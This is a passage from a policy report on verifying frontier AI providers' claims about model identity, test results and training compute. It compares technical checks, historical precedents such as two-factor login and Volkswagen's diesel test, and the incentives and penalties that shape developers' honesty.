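A customer who buys directly from Marlow has no such reference. *From Models to Services* (2026) points out that customers of a closed model can only compare its current answers with its earlier ones. This reveals a change, but not whether the first version was the one tested. A safety tester could solve this by saving a few thousand short answers from the model on the day of the test. Anyone with those answers could repeat the comparison every month for a few cents.

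Zhang, Sun and colleagues propose a method that requires more preparation from the auditor. Before release, the auditor gives each model a secret list of words and trains a small add-on that makes the model use these words slightly more often when it summarises its reasoning. The auditor can later count the words in the summaries that customers receive. This method requires the provider's participation and covers only the summary, so a different model could have written the answer.

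### Running logged answers again

A verifier who has the weights can check individual answers as well as compare averages. The provider logs the question, the answer and the settings, and the verifier runs the model on the same question to see whether it would have produced that answer. Checking an answer is often three to five times as fast as writing it, because the verifier can feed in the complete answer and process all its tokens at once. Rechecking 1% of Marlow's answers would therefore take about 0.2 to 0.3% of the computing needed to write all of them.

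The verifier also has to reproduce the random choices. For each new token, the model gives every candidate a score. The software adds a random number to each score and picks the highest total. These random numbers come from a seed, so a verifier with the same seed gets the same ones. Suppose "green" has a total of 5.4, "blue" 5.3 and "purple" 2.1. The verifier expects "green" and calculates:

gap = highest total − total of the token in the log

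A rounding difference between two chips might explain the gap of 0.1 if the log contains "blue", but it can't explain the gap of 3.3 if the log contains "purple".

*Hawkeye* (2026) notes that rounding affects a model's answers as well as its training. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers ran one question 1,000 times with random choice switched off and got 80 different answers. Because of this variation, their method averages the mismatch over many tokens instead of requiring an exact match, and compares the average with a limit based on honest runs with different chips and settings. With a shared seed, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly.

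In tests on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, 300 tokens were enough to distinguish weights compressed to 4 bits from the originals almost perfectly. Compression of only the model's working memory to 8 bits was harder to detect, typically requiring 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The smallest changes to the largest model could not be distinguished from normal differences between chips running the unmodified model, but they became detectable when the verifier used the same hardware and software as the provider.

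Someone has to decide which differences to treat as legitimate. Karvonen and colleagues found that one widely used program for running models deviated about as much as 8-bit compression did, and they excluded that program when they set the limit on acceptable deviation. A verifier who had included it would have accepted the compression too. The limit therefore helps define what counts as the same model, and a regulator should publish it in advance.

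Engineers can avoid the need for a limit by forcing every calculation into a fixed order. *EigenAI* (2026), a company's description of its own service, promises bit-for-bit identical output for the same model, chip type, prompt, seed and settings. A verifier can then check whether two answers are equal, but needs the same type of chip as the provider.

Anyone can already check an open model by re-execution, asking it questions with random sampling turned off so that no seed is needed. For a closed model, the verifier would need the weights, the hidden instructions and usually the seed, which, as Song notes, a customer never has. A regulator could run the check on a sealed cluster like the one proposed for training runs. The regulator would also need proof that the logged answers are the ones customers received, such as signed copies kept by customers. Customers might object to having their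 conversations rechecked, so the verifier could instead ask its own questions through an ordinary account.

### A signed fingerprint with each session

With hardware attestation, Marlow's servers would send a signed hash of the loaded weights at the start of each session. The customer's software would compare it with the hash on the test certificate and end the session if they differed. This check is the most direct way to link the tested model to the one in use, and the customer doesn't need to see the weights or collect any answers.

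To satisfy the whole-system definition, Marlow's hash would have to cover the system prompt, the safeguards and the router as well as the weights. The router would also need a signed hash from each model it can choose. The customer's encrypted connection would have to end inside the attested part of the machine, because otherwise the customer couldn't tell from the signature where the answers came from. If Marlow updated its safeguards every week, somebody would have to approve a new hash each time.

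Attestation requires trust in the chipmaker and, as Song objects, ties the service to particular graphics chips. It would not work on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, so a law requiring it could force some developers to change hardware.

Song's alternative is a cryptographic proof for each answer. The provider would serve its model as usual, then prove that randomly chosen pieces of the computation match its commitment. In the default setting, the check might not notice if just under half of the computation were wrong. Reducing this to a tenth would take 2,073 samples instead of 315, and about 6.6 times as much work. The prototype took 450 seconds to produce a proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, so customers of a large model would wait a long time for each proof.

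### Choosing a check

| | Access needed | Cost | Strength against a dishonest provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical test | An ordinary account and reference answers | Cents to about $1 per audit | Lowest |
| Re-execution | Weights, settings, logged answers and usually the seed | A fraction of the computing behind the answers checked | High for the answers checked, if the log is genuine |
| Hardware attestation | The provider's cooperation and suitable chips | New equipment, some loss of speed and approval of each update | High, if the chip is secure and the hash covers the whole system |

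Tests based only on a model's outputs are weaker when a provider tries to defeat them. They are still good at finding careless substitution and honest mistakes, and customers can run them without the provider's permission. A regulator could test every service statistically and use re-execution only for those with suspicious results. For models whose safeguards matter most, it would also need attestation, because a few hundred harmless questions can't show that a safeguard against weapons requests is still in place.

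Developers already check companies that host their models, since a badly run copy can damage the original's reputation. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi K2, does this with a tool called Kimi Vendor Verifier. Karvonen and colleagues cite results in which some vendors' versions were only 61 to 72% similar to the reference in how they used tools, such as search engines or calculators. Because Moonshot has published the weights, outsiders can repeat the comparison and apply it to Moonshot's own service too.

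## How inconvenient security measures came to be adopted

If Marlow had to prove its compute figure, its test result and its model's identity, it would take on extra work and lose some secrecy, mostly for other people's benefit. Engineers and regulators have asked people to accept inconvenient checks before. Six such efforts, from login codes to diesel tests, show how many people complied, whether they did so honestly, and what persuaded them.

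### Two-factor login

Two-factor login requires something besides a password, such as a code from a phone. The account's owner does the extra work but also benefits most, because a thief can no longer get in with the password alone.

Few people used two-factor authentication when it was optional. Google introduced it in 2011, and by January 2018 fewer than 10% of active accounts used it, according to CyberScoop's *Less than 10 percent of Google users turn on two-factor authentication*. A Google engineer said the company had not made it the default because it feared the inconvenience would drive users away. On Twitter, 2.6% of active accounts used it in the second half of 2021, up from 2.5% in the previous half-year, according to X's *Account Security*.

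In 2021, Google stopped relying on users to turn on two-step verification themselves. That October, Fortune (2021) reported that the company would switch it on for 150 million accounts by the end of the year and require it of people who run YouTube channels. *Making you safer with 2SV* (Kim, 2022) reported that Google had done so for over 150 million people and 2 million YouTube creators, and that attackers broke into half as many of their accounts as before. By November 2024, 70% of Google users had a second factor, according to *Mandatory MFA is coming to Google Cloud* (Upadhyay, 2024). The 2018 figure may use a different definition, but that is unlikely to explain so large a rise.

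Microsoft's business customers come closest to an experiment, because the company tried one remedy after another. Microsoft gives the share of its monthly business users who logged in with a second factor:

| What Microsoft did | Share of business users afterwards |
|---|---|
| Ran promotional campaigns (to 2017) | 0.7% |
| Made it free for every customer (2018) | 1.8% a year later |
| Switched it on by default for new customers (2019) | Over 25% |
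| Began extending the default to existing customers (2022) | Just over 37% in 2023 |

Removing the price raised adoption by 1.1 percentage points in a year. At that pace, universal use would have taken about 90 more years. The default raised adoption far more, even though customers could switch it off. More than 80% of new customers left it on, as did more than 94% of the existing customers who received it. *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World* (Weinert, 2022) announced the extension to existing customers who had not set up equivalent protection themselves. The default was not the only cause of the jump to 25%, because the pandemic sent office staff home in the same period and gave their employers another reason to tighten logins.

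Where companies removed the choice, adoption was almost complete. GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, began requiring a second factor from selected contributors in March 2023. Nearly 95% of those told to add one that year complied, according to GitHub's *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* (2024). Among all active contributors, including those not subject to the requirement, use rose by 54%. Microsoft reports that it has required a second factor for consumer accounts since 2013, and that by March 2025 it enforced one for all customers signing in to the website where they manage its cloud service.

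The feared backlash did not happen. Microsoft's customer retention improved by more than 5%, although the company had expected consumers to hate the rule. GitHub received a third fewer requests for help with two-factor login, which it attributes to design work before the launch. It also asked users to test their setup after 28 days, and a quarter of them fixed a mistake or replaced a lost device before it could lock them out. These figures come from the companies' own accounts of their success, but none of the companies made the rule optional again.

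Two-factor authentication hardly depended on users' honesty. The service checks the code itself, so nobody has to declare that they complied, and an account owner who faked the second step would only weaken their own protection.

### Encrypted web traffic

HTTPS encrypts the traffic between a browser and a website, so nobody in between can read or change it. The site's operator does the work, but visitors get most of the benefit. To offer HTTPS, a site needs a certificate from an organisation that browsers trust, confirming that the site's encryption key belongs to its web address.

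Netscape introduced HTTPS in the mid-1990s, but about 55 to 70% of page loads were still unencrypted in 2015, according to *Let’s Encrypt*, by Aas, Barnes and colleagues. A one-year certificate for a single address cost an average of $178 from the five largest sellers. Installing it often took an administrator more than an hour, and the work had to be repeated every year. Administrators let about a fifth of certificates lapse.

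Let's Encrypt, a non-profit whose founders co-wrote the paper, opened to the public in December 2015. Its certificates were free, and software could request, install and renew them automatically. StartCom, a company, had offered free certificates for non-commercial use since 2011 without much effect on the web as a whole. Because Let's Encrypt's certificates were both free and automated, companies that host websites could encrypt millions of them at once, and many site owners never had to make a decision. By January 2019, one hosting group had nearly 34 million addresses with Let's Encrypt certificates. Running Let's Encrypt cost about $3 million in 2018.

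The share of encrypted page loads climbed quickly. It was 39.5% when Let's Encrypt began and about 46% in August 2016, according to eWeek. Changelog's *Let's Encrypt* quotes the organisation's own figures of 58% in June 2017 and 81% about two and a half years later. In Google's Chrome browser the share rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020, as Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025), in *HTTPS by default*, report. (The totals differ because browsers have different users and count differently.)

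Free certificates cannot account for most of this. In September 2019, sites with Let's Encrypt certificates received only 3.7% of the secure connections that Aas and colleagues measured in a test version of Firefox. Let's Encrypt served a great many small sites, but most page loads go to a few large ones that could always afford a certificate. It made more difference among moderately popular sites. Of 141,000 sites that stayed among the million most visited, the share without encryption fell from 44% in September 2015 to 14% in January 2019. By then, 21% used Let's Encrypt, though many of those had previously bought certificates.

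Large sites had other reasons to switch, including browser warnings. Chrome began labelling unencrypted pages that asked for passwords or card numbers "Not secure" in January 2017, and extended the label to all unencrypted pages in July 2018. Shops wanted to avoid that label. The free certificates and the warnings arrived within about three years of each other, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed.

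Growth has largely stopped since 2020. Thompson and colleagues contacted the companies behind most of the remaining unencrypted traffic and found that many could have switched without much difficulty but hadn't got round to it. Google therefore planned to increase the pressure by having Chrome ask users for permission, by default, before opening an unencrypted public site for the first time. The change was due to begin with Chrome 154 in October 2026. In a trial, the typical user saw less than one such warning a week.

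A site cannot easily pretend to have HTTPS, because the browser checks the certificate on every visit. But the certificate shows only who controls the address, so a fraudster's website can have a valid one.

### Chip cards in American shops

A thief who copies a card's magnetic stripe can make a working duplicate. A chip is much harder to copy, because it produces a new code for each purchase. European shops used chip cards for years before American ones did. Switching to chips meant that shops had to buy new terminals, banks had to replace hundreds of millions of cards, and customers had to wait a little longer at the till.

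Under the old rules, the bank that issued a card usually paid when someone used a counterfeit copy in a shop, so a shopkeeper gained little from buying a chip terminal. On 1 October 2015 the large card networks began charging the fraud to whichever party had the older equipment, though they did not require anyone to upgrade. Suppose a thief bought an $800 television with a counterfeit card. If the bank had put a chip in the original card but the shop could read only magnetic stripes, the shop lost the $800. If the shop had a chip terminal but the bank had issued the original card without a chip, the bank lost it.

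Visa counted 392,000 American shop locations that accepted chip cards in September 2015 and about 3.7 million by mid-2019, about 80% of the total. It reported that counterfeit fraud at shops that had upgraded was 87% lower in March 2019 than in September 2015. Card networks gave petrol stations more time because new equipment cost far more there, moving their deadline from 2017 to 2020 and then to April 2021.

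The change of liability also hurt some businesses that were trying to comply. Many shops had bought terminals by the deadline but could not switch them on, because the companies that had to certify the equipment were overwhelmed. Several retailers sued the card networks in 2016 over the fraud losses they bore while waiting. An AI law that required certified evidence from every developer by the same date could cause the same problem, because there are few qualified auditors.

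Shops had little opportunity to cheat, since the network can see from each transaction how the terminal read the card. Criminals adapted by moving to online and telephone purchases, where the chip offers no protection. The Federal Reserve estimated that fraud in those purchases rose from $3.40 billion in 2015 to $4.57 billion in 2016, while fraud with cards used in person fell from $3.68 billion to $2.91 billion.

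### Signed addresses and signed routes

When someone types a web address, their computer looks up the numerical address in a directory called the DNS. DNSSEC signs the directory's answers so that nobody can forge them. Networks also announce to each other which numerical addresses they can reach, and a false announcement can divert traffic, as happened in 2008 when a Pakistani company trying to block YouTube inside Pakistan took it offline for much of the world. RPKI lets the holder of a block of addresses sign a statement of which network may announce it, so that other networks can reject false claims.

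DNSSEC and RPKI both require technicians to do careful work that their customers never see, and neither helps much until other people check the signatures. Yet their adoption has differed greatly. Engineers signed the top level of the DNS in 2010, but a research team led by Taejoong Chung found in 2017 that only about 1% of .com, .net and .org domains had signatures. Nearly a third of those lacked some of the records needed to check them. RPKI covered well under a fifth of IPv4 routes at the start of 2019. It passed half in May 2024, according to the monitor run by the American standards institute NIST.

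Much of the difference comes from how many people have to act. To sign a domain, its owner usually needs support from both the company that runs its directory entry and the company that sold the name, and has often had to copy a record from one to the other by hand. A mistake can make the site unreachable. By contrast, an address holder can sign up for RPKI on the website of the regional body that allocated the addresses, and that body also looks after the keys. A few large carriers can then protect many smaller networks by refusing to pass on false routes. AT&T began doing this in 2019, and several other carriers followed in 2020.

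DNSSEC also had a competitor in HTTPS, which already protected visitors from most forged addresses. DNSSEC's supporters hoped that a system called DANE would give it a new use by letting sites publish their encryption keys in the signed directory. But Aas and colleagues explain that browser makers would not support DANE until sites used it, and sites had no reason to use it until browsers supported it. Let's Encrypt avoided this problem because its certificates worked in existing browsers from the first day.

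Discounts helped DNSSEC spread in the Netherlands and Sweden. The organisations that run the two national domains charged less for signed names, and by 2017 about half the names under each were signed. A US government order that carried no penalty worked less well. It told agencies to sign their .gov domains by the end of 2009, and a survey by Secure64, which sells DNS software, found that about four in five missed the deadline.

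Outsiders can check compliance with either system. Anyone can look up a domain's signatures, and researchers can announce a deliberately invalid route for their own addresses and see which networks still pass it on.

### Electronic logs in trucks

American truck drivers may drive at most 11 hours within a 14-hour working day. For decades they recorded their hours on paper, and falsified them often enough that some called the logbooks "comic books". A driver who stopped on time could lose pay and make the employer's delivery late, while most of the benefit of a rested driver went to other people on the road.

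In 2012, Congress passed a law requiring trucks to have electronic logging devices, which connect to the engine and record when the truck is moving. The requirement took effect in December 2017. Many large companies already had such recorders, partly because they are useful for planning deliveries. Small companies and independent drivers mostly did not, and installed them because the law required it. From April 2018, inspectors could order a truck without a device off the road.

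Violations fell quickly. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration said that inspectors found a breach of the hours rules in 1.31% of driver inspections in May 2017 and 0.64% a year later. But the rule was meant to prevent accidents, and the agency had predicted 1,844 fewer crashes and 26 fewer deaths a year. In a 2021 paper, Scott, Balthrop and Miller compared small carriers with the largest ones, most of which already had the devices. They found that small carriers kept to the hours rules much better, but found no sign that accidents fell. Inspectors also caught small carriers' drivers speeding and driving unsafely more often, apparently because the drivers were trying to cover the same distance in fewer hours.

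The recorder made it harder to lie about driving time, as its designers intended, but it didn't remove the commercial pressure that had made drivers lie. A developer held to a compute limit would likewise have a reason to seek dangerous capabilities by means that use little compute, and it could still report its compute truthfully.

The device also left some room for dishonesty. It detects driving, but the driver still enters other work, such as loading, by hand. Manufacturers certify that their own devices meet the standard. The agency has since removed many models from its list.

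### Volkswagen and the diesel test

Every new car model sold in the United States must meet a limit on nitrogen oxides, gases that damage people's lungs. Manufacturers pay for the equipment that removes these gases, which can also make a diesel car use more fuel or cost more to run. All manufacturers adopted the test from the start because they cannot legally sell a model without a certificate.

Manufacturers did most of the testing themselves, with the car on rollers in a laboratory, following a published sequence of speeds. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected the test and turned the emission controls fully on only while it ran. Seven truck-engine makers had agreed to a settlement worth about $1 billion over similar software in 1998, yet regulators' routine tests missed Volkswagen's for about six years.

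The evidence came from outside the compulsory system. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, paid engineers at West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars on ordinary roads with instruments on board to measure emissions. In May 2014 they reported that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW generally stayed within the limit. The researchers could not tell why, and did not accuse Volkswagen of cheating.

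California's regulator pressed Volkswagen for an explanation for more than a year. The company blamed technical faults and recalled cars to fix them, but the regulator's later tests showed little improvement. Volkswagen admitted the truth in September 2015, after the authorities made clear they would not certify its 2016 diesels without an answer. The software was in about 480,000 cars in the United States and some 11 million worldwide. In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, on top of a far larger sum to compensate owners and repair or buy back cars. The same year, the European Union began requiring road tests of new models in addition to the laboratory test.

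### Does adoption require compulsion?

The cases only partly support the common view that inconvenient measures fail unless somebody compels people to accept them. Uptake stayed very low where adoption took voluntary effort and nobody changed the terms: 2.6% of Twitter accounts, 0.7% of Microsoft's business users and about 1% of .com domains. But of the measures that spread, only truck logs and diesel tests did so mainly because of a law.

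| Measure | Who bore the inconvenience | Who gained most | What raised adoption | Gain from faking compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-factor login | Account owners | Account owners | Defaults, then requirements by the providers | None |
| HTTPS | Website operators | Visitors | Free automatic certificates and browser warnings | Small, and browsers check |
| Chip cards | Shops and banks | Whoever had paid for fraud | Liability for fraud | Small, and card networks check |
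| DNSSEC | Domain owners and their suppliers | Visitors | Discounts, in a few countries | Small |
| RPKI | Network operators | Holders of addresses and their users | Simple signing, and filtering by large carriers | Small |
| Truck logs | Drivers and carriers | Other road users | Law | Large |
| Diesel tests | Manufacturers | People who breathe the air | Law | Very large |

Lowering the price of a security measure did little unless the measure also took less effort to adopt. Microsoft's second factor and StartCom's certificates were free, but both still required work that most people didn't do. Defaults removed both the work and the decision. They worked best with people who had no strong objection, including most of the customers who left Microsoft's setting unchanged.

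The card networks' liability shift worked without a ban or a subsidy because each shop had to bear a share of the fraud losses that its old terminal allowed. This was possible only because those losses could be measured in dollars and the networks could establish for each purchase whose equipment was out of date.

In most of the successful cases, the pressure came from a gatekeeper, a company that others need in order to do business. Browser makers, card networks, GitHub and the large internet carriers could each penalize people who refused. If this counts as compulsion, much of the original claim holds, though not for Microsoft's default, which customers were free to reject. Gatekeepers have practical advantages over legislators because they can test a rule on a few users first and reverse it if it goes wrong. But they also choose which rules to impose, and may not choose the ones the public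 needs.

Six cases can't establish a rule, and in most of them several things changed at once. They are also well known and well documented, whereas measures that were abandoned with little notice tend to leave little data. The cases do show that security measures can be adopted without legal compulsion, and the missed .gov deadline shows that an official order is not always enough.

### Which cases resemble AI attestation

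Two-factor login is the least useful precedent for attestation. Google and Microsoft had to get many millions of people to adopt it, and turning it on by default worked very well because most of them were indifferent. A law on frontier models would cover perhaps a dozen companies, each with lawyers and engineers who would study every setting. If Marlow preferred not to be measured and its chips came with attestation switched on, it would switch attestation off.

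Attestation could spread partly as HTTPS and chip cards did. A cloud provider or large customer could require a signed model fingerprint, much as browsers require a certificate, and the check would run automatically in every session. This suits claims about a model's identity, since honest providers would have little to lose by it. Shifting liability, as card networks did with chip cards, looks harder because a court could seldom trace a disaster to a missing attestation as neatly as a card network traces a fraudulent purchase to an old terminal.

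The nearest precedents for verifying training compute and dangerous capabilities are the truck logs and especially the diesel test. Volkswagen, like Marlow, was one of a small number of large firms under a legal duty. It wanted a low reading, knew the test in advance and controlled the product being measured. Getting such firms to take part is fairly easy, because a regulator can identify them all and keep their products off the market. Getting an accurate reading is harder, and neither a default nor a lower price helps with that.

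The West Virginia engineers didn't need Volkswagen's permission, because anyone could obtain one of its cars and drive it. Researchers can likewise use an ordinary account to test an AI model that is on sale. But the model's answers don't show how much compute went into training it, so an outside check of Marlow's figure would have to start from records that Marlow doesn't control.

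## Why developers and users have different reasons to comply

An office worker who ignores a password rule wants to save time, while a company that hides a training run may want others to believe something false. Because their motives may differ, people's tendency to avoid inconvenient security measures doesn't show that developers will avoid attestation, even though attestation is inconvenient. That tendency also has exceptions, since people accepted login codes and chip cards once someone changed the terms.

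### When it makes sense to ignore security advice

Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) that people who ignore security advice are usually making a sensible choice, because following it would burden them more than the attacks do. He was disagreeing with security experts, who have often called end users lazy.

Suppose an attack hits 1% of people each year, and each victim spends ten hours recovering. Averaged over everyone, the loss is six minutes a year, or just under one second a day. Any precaution that takes each person longer than that per day wastes more time than it saves, even if it stops every attack.

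Herley made the same calculation for phishing, where criminals use fake websites to steal passwords. He estimated American losses at $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each of 180 million adults online. At the minimum wage, that is worth less than three minutes of a person's time. If everyone spent a minute a day checking web addresses, the time would be worth $15.9 billion a year (at twice the minimum wage), about 265 times the losses. Banks, which usually refunded their customers, bore most of those losses.

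He didn't conclude that the advice was useless, since strong passwords are better than weak ones. But the people who write the rules ignore the time other people spend following them. They also tend to describe the worst possible outcome, while end users respond to the usual one, in which nothing bad happens.

This suggests a more accurate first premise, that people avoid measures when the burden on them outweighs the benefit to them. It also fits the success of Microsoft's default. Whether developers will avoid attestation then depends on how much it burdens them and what they get in return.

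### What a developer has to gain and lose

The companies that a law on frontier models would cover employ experts who can automate attestation, so it would require no daily work. The low-compute tests by Choi and colleagues would take about 81,000 chip-hours for Marlow's run, or $162,000 at $2 per chip-hour. Even the highest estimate for zero-knowledge proofs of a large run, $10 million, is 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion a year. The work and expense of attestation are therefore a weak reason for such a company to refuse, though lost secrets and delayed releases could cost it much more.

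A developer has more reason to misreport its training compute if an honest report would subject it to extra duties. If it understates its compute to avoid a safety review, it saves the cost of the review, while any harm the review would have prevented falls mostly on other people. An end user who ignores password advice, by contrast, saves a few minutes and mainly endangers their own account.

The computer scientist Ross Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), traced many security failures to arrangements like this, where the party able to protect a system doesn't suffer when the protection fails. He cited the economist Hal Varian's remark that people might spend $100 on software to protect their own computer, but hardly $1 to stop criminals using it to attack Amazon. If Marlow pays for a test for dangerous capabilities, the test will likewise mostly protect other people.

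Anderson's best example is about cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries became careless and eventually suffered waves of fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud.

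Mandatory attestation would shift the burden of proof in a similar way. Marlow would have to show that its figure is true, so poor records would hurt its case, whereas they help Marlow when a regulator has to show that the figure is false.

Liability alone would not fully correct the incentives, because a company can lose no more than it owns. A bank can refund a stolen $200, but no developer could pay for a catastrophe that killed thousands of people. Herley's calculation is also a poor guide here, because it works for frequent, small losses that researchers can count, while the laws on frontier models are meant to prevent disasters that may be unprecedented.

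### Which proofs customers would ask for

Customers gain the most from proof of model identity because their products may stop working properly if Marlow substitutes a cheaper model. Marlow therefore has a commercial reason to supply a signed fingerprint when a large customer asks for one.

Customers also want test results, but mainly for qualities that affect their own use of a model. A hospital wants to know how often a model makes mistakes about drug doses. It has much less reason to pay for evidence that the same model can't help a stranger make a biological weapon. Some customers would prefer a model with fewer safeguards because it refuses fewer requests. Market demand could therefore produce good evidence about usefulness but very little about danger.

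Hardly any customer loses money when a developer understates its training compute, because the model works equally well whatever figure is reported. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), an article in a Brazilian business magazine, suggests that companies ask AI suppliers about training data, the handling of their own information and monitoring after release. Compute isn't on the list, and a sensible buyer could leave it out too. Regulators and the public they protect need the figure, as do honest rivals who have reported theirs.

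*Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) similarly distinguishes users, who need a way to identify the model and see its test results, from auditors, who need to know how the developer trained it and with how much compute. Aguirre and Millet expect developers to under-report training even without bad intentions, because competition is fierce and training involves many unplanned changes. Millet's company, Mithril Security, sells this kind of security technology, so it gains if regulators agree with the paper.

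The two organisations behind the article, Mithril and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, also released a free prototype. It uses a security chip found in most servers to tie a fine-tuned model to the code and data that produced it. The prototype covers only fine-tuning, and no outsider had audited it at release. A finished version would make proof cheaper, but a lower price alone did little to increase adoption of two-factor login.

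Some buyers are large enough to set terms for everyone. Aguirre and Millet note that the US Army asked industry in 2023 for information about an "AI bill of materials", a record of what went into a model. A government that buys a lot of AI could require proof of compute as a condition of sale. This requirement would work much like a mandate, except that a developer could avoid it by not selling to the government.

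### Why disclosure should spread

Economists have a reason to expect honest companies to volunteer proof. Anderson uses the standard example of a used-car market with 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which are which, so buyers will offer no more than the average, $2,000. The owners of good cars then keep them, only bad cars are left for sale, and the price falls to $1,000.

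The result is different if sellers can prove what they have, as Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate papers in 1981. Suppose five developers have models with safety scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10, and each can either prove its score or say nothing. If all stay silent, customers assume the average, 50, so the developers with 90 and 70 gain by publishing. Customers then assume that the remaining three average 30, so the developer with 50 publishes too. The last two average 20, so the developer with 30 also publishes. Only the developer with 10 stays silent, and customers can work out its score from that.

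Declarations alone can't start this process, because the developer with 10 could claim 90. Attestation could, at least for facts that a signature can establish. If Grossman and Milgrom's reasoning held for AI, governments would only need to make proof easy to provide, and developers would eventually disclose voluntarily.

But this holds only if proof costs little, and if customers notice when a company says nothing and know that it could have answered. The people who see the answers also have to agree on which are better. That last condition roughly holds for model identity but fails badly for training compute, because a regulator may see a large figure as a sign of danger while a customer sees it as a sign of quality. A developer could reasonably worry that publishing the figure would attract the regulator's attention and help competitors, and expect to lose no sales by staying silent.

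### What companies disclose in practice

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run mainly by Stanford researchers, scores AI companies on 100 questions about what they make public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average score of about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. Training compute was among the topics companies disclosed least about.

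The drop in scores exaggerates the decline in disclosure. Wan and colleagues tightened the questions, leaving only nine of the 100 unchanged. They also scored several companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney, which tied for last with 14 each. Still, some companies withdrew information. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed training compute of 6×10^23 FLOP in 2024 but gave no figure for its 2025 entry, and it was still one of the three highest scorers.

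Companies also became less willing to take part. Of the companies researchers contacted, 74% agreed to submit a report in 2024 but only 30% did in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). One company that declined said its team was too busy. Another said this kind of transparency was not appropriate for companies that sell to businesses, although the three top scorers all sell to businesses.

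IBM scored 95, so a company can answer nearly all the questions and stay in business. Yet five of the largest developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all ended up in the middle of the ranking, although in theory silent competitors should look bad next to IBM and start to publish. Wan and colleagues suggest that these five want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a high one. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes the differences mainly to each company's own priorities, not to industry-wide incentives.

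There is some evidence of customer demand. On questions about the resources used to build a model, such as data and compute, the four companies that sell mainly to businesses scored on average about five times as high as the others. Business customers may ask more questions and be able to insist on answers. However, two of the three top scorers, IBM and Writer, are also not racing to build the most capable models, so they may have fewer secrets that a rival would want.

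The Index counts published statements, which are easier and less risky for a developer to make than to prove. If the largest companies won't voluntarily publish a compute figure, they seem unlikely to offer evidence for it.

### Promises without a penalty

A developer can also promise good behaviour in advance. In 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including on outside testing and the security of model weights. Jennifer Wang and colleagues later scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half, and the average for the security of weights was 17%. An outsider can't tell whether a low score means that a company's security was poor or that the company said nothing about it.

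Companies can also change their commitments. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier safety commitments, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). The institute gave no company a grade above C+. The grades deserve some caution because the institute favours strict regulation and chose the criteria itself, but anyone can compare the old and new texts of a published commitment.

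A company may make a promise sincerely and still drop it later, when keeping it would delay a product and a rival has made no such promise. Voluntary attestation would have the same weakness. Marlow could publish signed compute figures for three years and stop in the fourth, when its figure crossed a threshold. That would break no rule under a purely voluntary scheme, though the timing should at least draw a regulator's attention.

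### What a false report is worth

If developers won't volunteer the truth, the law has to make lying unprofitable. Suppose Marlow has grown to an annual turnover of $20 billion and would gain $100 million from a false report. In the simplest model, the lie pays if:

gain > probability of detection × penalty

The EU's maximum fine, 3% of turnover, would be $600 million for Marlow. The break-even probability of being caught is therefore 100 ÷ 600, or about 17%. If Marlow thinks the probability is 10%, the expected fine is $60 million and it expects to come out $40 million ahead by lying. At 25%, the expected fine rises to $150 million, so honesty is cheaper.

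| Penalty for one false report | Amount | Probability of detection needed to deter a $100 million gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3% of a $20 billion turnover | $600 million | 17% |
| $1 million a day for a year | $365 million | 27% |
| 3% of a $1 billion turnover | $30 million | No probability is enough |
| A single penalty of $1 million | $1 million | No probability is enough |

California's maximum penalty for one violation, $1 million, would not deter this lie even if the state caught every liar. The daily penalties in the FRONTIER Act could deter it, but only if the lie lasted more than 100 days. A fine set as a percentage of turnover works well against large companies but poorly against a laboratory with little revenue and a very capable model.

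The $100 million gain is an assumption, but a reasonable one. A company with a turnover of $20 billion takes in that much in less than two days. A day's delay would cost it less than a day's revenue, because most customers would keep paying for the old model. Even so, if a false report brought an important release forward by several months, the gain could exceed the largest possible fine, which at 3% of turnover is about 11 days' revenue.

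The model leaves out many factors, some of which would give Marlow more reason to be honest. Marlow could lose customers and staff if it were exposed. If it expected to lose $1 billion that way, the break-even probability under the EU fine would fall from 17% to about 6%, and even with the $1 million penalty it would be 10%. A regulator might also make Marlow give up the gain, or keep the model off the market. Executives decide whether to lie, so the threat of prison for the person who signs may deter them more than a fine that shareholders pay.

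Other omitted factors make lying more attractive. Regulators seldom impose the maximum fine, and a tenth of it, $60 million, would not deter a gain of $100 million even if Marlow were certain to be caught. Fines also come late, as American regulators took about six years to catch Volkswagen. A company that discounts future costs at 10% a year would value a $600 million fine six years away at about $340 million, which raises the break-even probability to 30%. Marlow may also overestimate its ability to avoid detection.

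Whether repeated lying pays can depend on how the regulator counts violations. Suppose Marlow gains $100 million from a false report in each of five years, and the regulator then checks all five, with a 10% chance of exposing each. The chance of exposing at least one is 41% (1 − 0.9^5). If one discovery led the regulator to punish all five reports, the expected fine would be about $1.2 billion, well above the total gain of $500 million. If the regulator treated them as a single violation, the expected fine would be about $250 million, and lying would still pay. Legislators can specify in one sentence how to count violations, and in this example that choice changes the expected fine more than doubling the fine would.

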